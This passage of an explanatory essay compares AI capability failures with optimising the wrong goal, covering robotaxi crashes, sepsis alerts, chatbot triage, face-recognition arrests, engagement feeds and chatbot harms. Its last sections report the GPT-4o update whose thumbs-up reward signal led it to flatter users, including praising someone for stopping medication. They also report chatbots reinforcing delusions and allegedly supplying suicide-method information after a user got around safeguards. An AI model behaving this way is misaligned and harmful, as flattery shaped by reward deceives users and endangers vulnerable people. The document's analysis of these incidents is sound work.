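Less severe crashes are far more common. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 crashes with Tesla driver assistance in which airbags deployed between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times the number a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. One possible reason is that more of the driving is now in cities, but highway crashes also rose, by 160%. The comparison between crashes and miles is rough because the crash figures cover driver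 assistance in general, while the mileage figures cover only FSD.

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which began driving without safety monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million driverless miles. At least two people went to hospital. In five crashes, a remote human operator was driving, usually after the car had stopped or could not proceed, but Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged. These five crashes seem to involve both a capability failure in the software and a human driving error.

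Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has faced several regulatory actions over how its cars follow traffic rules. It issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said its fix was in place, and that Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

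Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two further problems, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The state did so partly because three cars had driven into construction zones and one had tried to get past a police car slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

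### Why raw counts mislead

Many of the reported crashes have little to do with the automated car's driving. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025 for NHTSA. The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes where the system was engaged. Rear-end collisions were the most common type, and in 97% of them another vehicle hit the automated one. The automated vehicle drove forward into an object, parked vehicle, pedestrian or animal in only 10% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles.

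Even so, a car hit from behind is sometimes at fault. The two stationary Teslas would appear not to be at fault in a table of crash types, but stopping in a live lane may have been the failure.

Crash counts for different companies are not comparable. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report driver-assistance crashes only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The threshold for automated driving systems is lower, so companies must also report some crashes that only damage property. Cars that transmit data automatically also produce more reports than cars whose makers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. In June 2025, NHTSA introduced a minimum amount of damage for reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles, which could reduce the count even if safety does not improve.

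The main limitation of NHTSA's crash data is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. When the agency first released the data, it warned that they cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers. Waymo's school bus incidents are also hard to interpret without mileage, because most of them may have happened after the fix simply because the cars drove many more miles in that period. The rate of incidents per school bus encountered would show whether the fix helped, but the public record does not include it.

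### Comparisons with human drivers

The most detailed comparison per mile comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) uses NHTSA crash reports and the company's mileage data to compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

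Waymo had a stake in the result, and the results of such studies depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. But the crash reports are public, and moderate changes to the benchmark probably wouldn't eliminate an effect this large.

Insurers have been more cautious. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the institute considers Waymo's data promising but narrow. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses before insurers price automated miles differently. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury liability claims than human-driven vehicles over 25 million miles. But Waymo produced the study jointly with the reinsurer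 Swiss Re, so it was not independent.

The results also vary by place. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports on a newer study in which robotaxis were safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix. A good record on that city's wide, dry streets is weak evidence of safety in snow. Waymo's results also don't apply to Tesla, whose cars use different sensors and software. Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than with human drivers, but a person supervises those miles, so the figure measures the software and the driver together.

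### How many miles without a death are enough?

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to prove itself on them. American roads see about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is approximately:

chance of no deaths = e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. This requires rn = −ln(0.05), which is about 3:

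n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.1 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) arrived at 275 million miles from a slightly lower death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, and a second raises it to about 570 million.

Tesla's 2 million driverless miles are far too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers would cause about 0.02 deaths over that distance, and even a fleet ten times as deadly would have an 80% chance of completing it without a death. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study are also too few, so Kusano and colleagues compared injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more frequent and therefore reveal differences over fewer miles.

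The calculation also assumes that the fleet's death rate stays constant and that its miles are as dangerous as the average American mile. Neither assumption is quite true. Companies update their software every few months, so the cars may be running very different software by the end of 275 million miles. Most robotaxis drive on city streets, where speeds are lower than on rural highways, so crashes tend to be less deadly.

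### The car that rolled through stop signs

A vehicle recall can concern intended behavior rather than a lack of skill. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because it had designed FSD to roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if the driver's settings allowed it, the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Traffic law requires a full stop, and after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

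A more skilled car with the same instructions would still have rolled through stop signs, so this was competent misalignment. The developer and some drivers wanted the behaviour, while the regulator and presumably many pedestrians did not. The case adds thousands of cars to the recall totals, but Tesla said it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. Rolling through could still have made a capability failure more dangerous, since a car that fails to detect a cyclist does less damage if it stops anyway.

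The Cruise car behaved similarly before its crash. Koopman found that it more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react when the Nissan threw her back into the lane. Better prediction would not have removed this behavior and might have strengthened it.

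### Skill, and the crashes that never happen

Capability failures on the road seem to decline as automated vehicles become more skilled. Uber and Cruise both identified software changes that would have prevented their crashes, and Waymo's injury rates are far below those of human drivers. But the decline is uneven. Waymo's cars can be excellent at intersections and still mishandle school buses, and their skill on city streets did not carry over to closed freeway lanes. As their vehicles improve, companies also tend to move them onto harder roads, where new kinds of failure appear.

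A system that causes some crashes and prevents others can be judged by its net effect:

net change in crashes = miles driven × (system's crash rate − human crash rate)

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet has 20 over the same distance. Other drivers were to blame for 15 of those, and software mistakes caused the other 5. The fleet has had 80 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, but it has caused 5 that better software would have avoided.

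A city deciding whether to allow the fleet should care mainly about the 80. The 5 are more relevant to comparing capability failures with competent misalignment, because they measure the harm caused by a lack of skill. Harm has to be counted the same way in both categories. If the lives that automated cars save could offset their mistakes, then the pleasure people get from a click-maximising feed would have to offset its harm, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

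## Errors in medicine and in identifying people

Researchers have measured the errors of medical AI in detail, but rarely how many patients those errors harm. There is no good count of how often police face recognition searches go wrong, though the press has documented more than a dozen wrongful arrests. Most of the mistakes in both fields are capability failures. Unlike a driverless car's mistakes, they usually reach a doctor, patient or police officer who could catch them before they cause harm.

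### An alarm that was usually wrong

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects it before the staff do. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

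In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, comparing its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis.

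That figure depends on three others. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, which was 33%. Specificity is the share of other stays that trigger no alert, which was 83%. Prevalence is the share of all stays that involve sepsis, which was 6.6%. Together they give:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

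The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 typical stays:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate made most of the alerts false. If the model had caught all 66 cases, it would still have raised 159 false alarms, and only 29% of its alerts would have been correct.

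The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the total) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, saying a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. That is true, but it would also have missed more patients with sepsis. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

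The billing codes make the case harder to classify. They record what a hospital charged for, so a model that matched them perfectly could still be wrong about who was ill, or when. To the extent that Epic built its model around these codes, some of its errors came from the choice of target, and a more capable model would still have made them. A better-known health-care algorithm similarly predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Epic's model also treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it partly detected suspicions doctors already had.

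### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Its developers changed the target to a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train the model on data from their own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. One measure was the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, which would be 50% by guessing. The old version's result was 63% in the Michigan study and between 65% and 84% in the new one, depending on the health system. The new version's result was between 82% and 92%.

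Most of the new version's alerts were still false. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each system to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. They calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The 60% figure is somewhat high because the test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on these patients' scores. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so if they count as missed, the model caught only about 42%.

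By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health-care organisations still had the old one. Some of the old model's errors therefore continue because hospitals have not switched to its more capable replacement.

Neither test shows how many patients the software harmed. A missed alert does no harm if a nurse notices the sepsis anyway, and a false one may take up only a few minutes of staff time. But patients could be harmed if staff assume that no alert means no sepsis, or see so many false alarms that they ignore a real one.

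A rough calculation shows how large the unmeasured effect could be. American hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults for sepsis each year, and studies link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. About 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. If misplaced trust in software delayed treatment by an hour for 1% of patients nationally (an invented figure), and the 4% is a causal effect, those 17,000 delays would cause about 70 extra deaths a year. Useful alerts that led to treatment an hour earlier for the same number of people would save about as many lives. Neither effect would be likely to show up in an incident database, because the patients were already gravely ill.

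### Recalled devices

Recalls are a closer measure of real faults in medical AI, though not of injuries. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, were linked to 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or losses of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

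A wrong measurement is a clear capability failure, but a device that stops working may have an engineering fault that has little to do with AI. The number of separate faults is also uncertain, because one fault can lead to several recall numbers and one recall number can cover several devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This suggests that testing on patients before sale would have caught some of the errors, although companies may also be more willing to validate their better products. Recalls probably undercount errors, because a device that is wrong slightly too often can stay on the market for years if nobody compares its output with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

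### Chatbots as medical advisers

Many people now ask chatbots whether a symptom is serious. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment on how well this works. (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these situations. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

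| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

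Information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they read the models' answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user supplied more information later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they typically suggested about two possibilities, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. Users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

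The models themselves made some of the errors. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

These errors were all on invented cases, and none of the participants had the illness they described. A frightened person with a real headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or less carefully. The experiment took place in late 2024, with models that are now well behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it unclear whether their users would do better. In their data, a model's scores on exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did when using it. Having another model play the patient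 didn't predict the results either, because the simulated patients did better than the human participants.

Triage advice could also be competently misaligned. Bean and colleagues note that developers may have an incentive to make chatbots send people to hospital too readily. That would protect the company but burden patients and crowded emergency departments. People who used the models did not rate their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did, so the experiment offers little evidence that this was happening.

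### What greater skill can do

Newer systems are much better at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in stages. It chooses questions, examinations and tests for the patient, then revises its hypotheses as the results come in. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts directed by an "orchestrator".

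Researchers tested Microsoft's system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was right in 83% of them, while general physicians were right in 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and some came from how Microsoft organised them.

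As with robotaxis, the natural comparison is with the people the system would replace. On the hard cases, it made 17 errors for every 64 that physicians made using their reference books. If these results carried over to hospitals, the benefit could easily outweigh the harm from the system's own mistakes.

The results do not yet show that the system would save lives. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The simulation also left out the specialists and teams who normally handle such puzzling cases, and who would presumably have done better than generalists working alone. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

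Doctors may not make good use of an AI system that outperforms them. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them either way. In another, physicians who used a language model diagnosed only marginally better than those who didn't, and the model alone outperformed both groups.

### Arrests after mistaken face matches

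Police face recognition compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of known faces and ranks the closest matches. Officers have sometimes arrested a person it matched without adequately checking whether that person could have committed the crime.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she babysat four children. She spent about six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

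A little investigation might have prevented Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit accuses the detective of relying solely on a facial recognition match, although department policy treats such matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

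A third suit, by a man in Florida, names several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out people who plead guilty or never learn how the police found them. It's also impossible to calculate a rate of wrongful arrests without knowing the number of searches.

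The technical error resembles the false sepsis alarms, in that a small error rate among very many innocent people produces a lot of mistakes:

expected false matches per search = chance that the software wrongly matches one face × number of faces in the database

If the software wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of 10 million faces will produce about 10 false matches. Software ten times as accurate would produce one, but a database ten times as large would bring the number back to 10. The software also selects people who look like the suspect, so an officer or witness who compares the two photographs may well agree with the match. An alibi or a bank record is a better check because it doesn't depend on the person's face.

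### How much would more skill have prevented?

Flawless face recognition would have prevented almost all of these arrests, and a detective who asked where the person had been that day would very probably have done the same. The harm required both the software's mistake and the officer's failure to check, so the blame should not be divided into shares that add up to 100%. The arrests are capability failures by the working test, but police forces could prevent most such arrests without better software.

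The new sepsis model is more accurate than the old one, but still not accurate enough. At the 60% setting, the old model raised 6 to 13 false alarms for each case it found, and the new one raises 3 to 7. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems in the study, the new model wrongly flagged about 6% of patients without sepsis. For half of its alerts to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 2% while the model caught just as many cases.

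The chatbots could name a relevant condition 95% of the time when they saw the whole scenario, so perfect medical knowledge could have added only about five percentage points. More was lost when people consulted the chatbots, because the models did not draw out their symptoms and the users did not adopt correct suggestions. These are partly failures of skill too, since a good doctor knows how to question a patient and make the important advice stand out, but they are skills that exam questions don't test.

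Chatbot users often passed over correct suggestions, whereas the detectives allegedly trusted a wrong one. Trust in wrong outputs is likely to become the more common problem as systems improve, because people have less reason to check software that is nearly always right. The harm depends on both the error rate and the checking:

harmful errors = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches

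Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users miss a fifth of the errors, so 2% of cases end in harm. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases but its users miss four-fifths of the errors, 1.6% end in harm. In this invented example, the error rate falls by four-fifths but the rate of harm falls by only a fifth. If the new version also attracted twice as many users, total harm would rise.

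## Deployed systems that optimised the wrong measure

More capable software would have prevented most of the crashes and misdiagnoses described so far. But some widely used systems have caused harm while doing well on the measure their developers chose. The best-documented example is a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs. Social media feeds and flattering chatbots reach far more people, but how much harm they have done is much less certain.

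### Predicting costs instead of needs

American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so many use software to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used such product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

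The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs, which its developers used as a proxy for medical need. Costs also depend on access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their care costs more. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

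Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other rarely gets an appointment and costs $7,000. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost will give the first patient priority, even if its predictions are perfect, although the second may need help more. The usual checks would not reveal a problem, because the deployed algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*.

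Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the model predicted had a smaller effect. When they trained new models on the same data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted both health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84%.

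This is about as clear a case of competent misalignment as there is, since a better predictor of costs would have been just as unfair. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the evidence comes from only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The study also measured who was selected for help, not how much sicker the others became without it.

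### How a feed ranks posts

Most social media feeds rank posts by engagement, which means how users respond to them. For each post, the software predicts the probability (P) of several responses and adds them up:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The company chooses the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on), and the posts with the highest scores appear first. In April 2023, Twitter used ten kinds of engagement to score tweets, including lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

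The formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with users' stated values. Replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what they saw next, and users often replied to posts they disagreed with.

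Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that when people replied angrily to posts, the algorithm showed them more posts like those. Bier said X had since given much more weight to replies to friends' posts, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If that's right, the problem was in how the algorithm weighted replies rather than in its predictions.

### What the experiments found

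In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users to test whether the platform's ranking favoured hostile posts (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users rated both sets in a random order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

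| Rating | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking favoured angry political tweets that users said they did not want, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets and could not tell whether those reactions lasted.

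*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment on the effect of hostile posts, run during the 2024 US election campaign. For a week, 1,256 users of X used a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

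Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt colder by 2.5 points (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the extension warmed feelings by only about two points even though it removed 91% of the hostile posts. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

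Studies that switched a platform's whole algorithm on or off have not found an effect on polarisation. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 election campaign. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The chronological feed showed less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

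One possible explanation is that an algorithm's effects persist after it is turned off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of current issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

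Persistence is only a partial explanation, because even switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on polarisation or wellbeing. A move towards conservative opinions isn't a harm in itself, though users might reasonably object to software changing their politics without their knowledge.

The experiments indicate that ranking by engagement promotes posts that make people angry, and that those posts make people feel slightly worse about their opponents for at least a few days. They cannot rule out slower effects on a whole society, such as politicians learning to write angrier posts, because the control groups live in that society too.

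Some popular claims about feeds have less support. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) lists radicalisation on YouTube among the harms of AI systems that optimise exactly as instructed. But Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for such content.

### Verdicts and allegations about young users

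American courts have considered a different harm, to the mental health of children and teenagers. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $6 million (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed.

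A New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had committed thousands of violations, in a case about children's mental health and sexual exploitation. The penalty was $375 million, and in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month. Meta disputes the verdict.

The largest payment was a settlement in August, in which Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states alleged that Meta had deliberately designed features that addict children and hidden the dangers from the public. The settlement ended the trial in its second week, before a jury could decide whether this was true. The sum is about one month of Meta's revenue, and it reflects what both sides expected from a trial more than it reflects any estimate of the harm.

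Later cases have ended the same way. In November, Snap settled with two teenagers just before opening statements, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had done so (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The terms are confidential. Thousands of individual lawsuits and about 1,200 from school districts remain, and their claims are still allegations.

Even the verdicts provide little evidence about AI in particular. A civil jury decides whether a company more likely than not harmed the plaintiff, and these cases concerned the design of whole platforms. Meta's settlement includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a stop to notifications during school hours and restrictions on "like" counts, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A platform could have addictive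 notifications and like counts without any AI, so even if the juries were right about the harm, only part of it belongs in a comparison of AI failures.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted examples, including one where the model praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

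OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers according to a score that combines several signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that the new signal and these changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

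Adding a new signal can change which answer scores highest. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 6. In users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the honest answer scores 5 and the flattering one 9. If the two scores are added, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13.

| Weight on primary signal and thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
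|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With the second set of weights, training would reward flattery, although neither signal's opinion of the two answers has changed.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it could not show that the model had learned to please people too much.

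Some users did want a warmer chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it quickly brought the older model back for paying customers. (This was GPT-4o without the April update, but critics still considered it too agreeable.)

### Delusions and suicides

The most serious claims about agreeable chatbots are that they have encouraged delusions and contributed to suicides. Some of the conversations are public, so the chatbots' behaviour is often better established than its effects.

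Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript and found unwavering agreement with Brooks in more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages. Brooks might have developed some other delusion without ChatGPT, but it clearly reinforced this one.

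In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and the others mostly over delusions. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so those allegations were not tested in court either.

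OpenAI has published estimates of how many people show signs of crisis. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% or so (the groups may overlap) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to:

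800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

These figures are not estimates of harm, because many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were in crisis. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure, so small changes in method could change the figures considerably.

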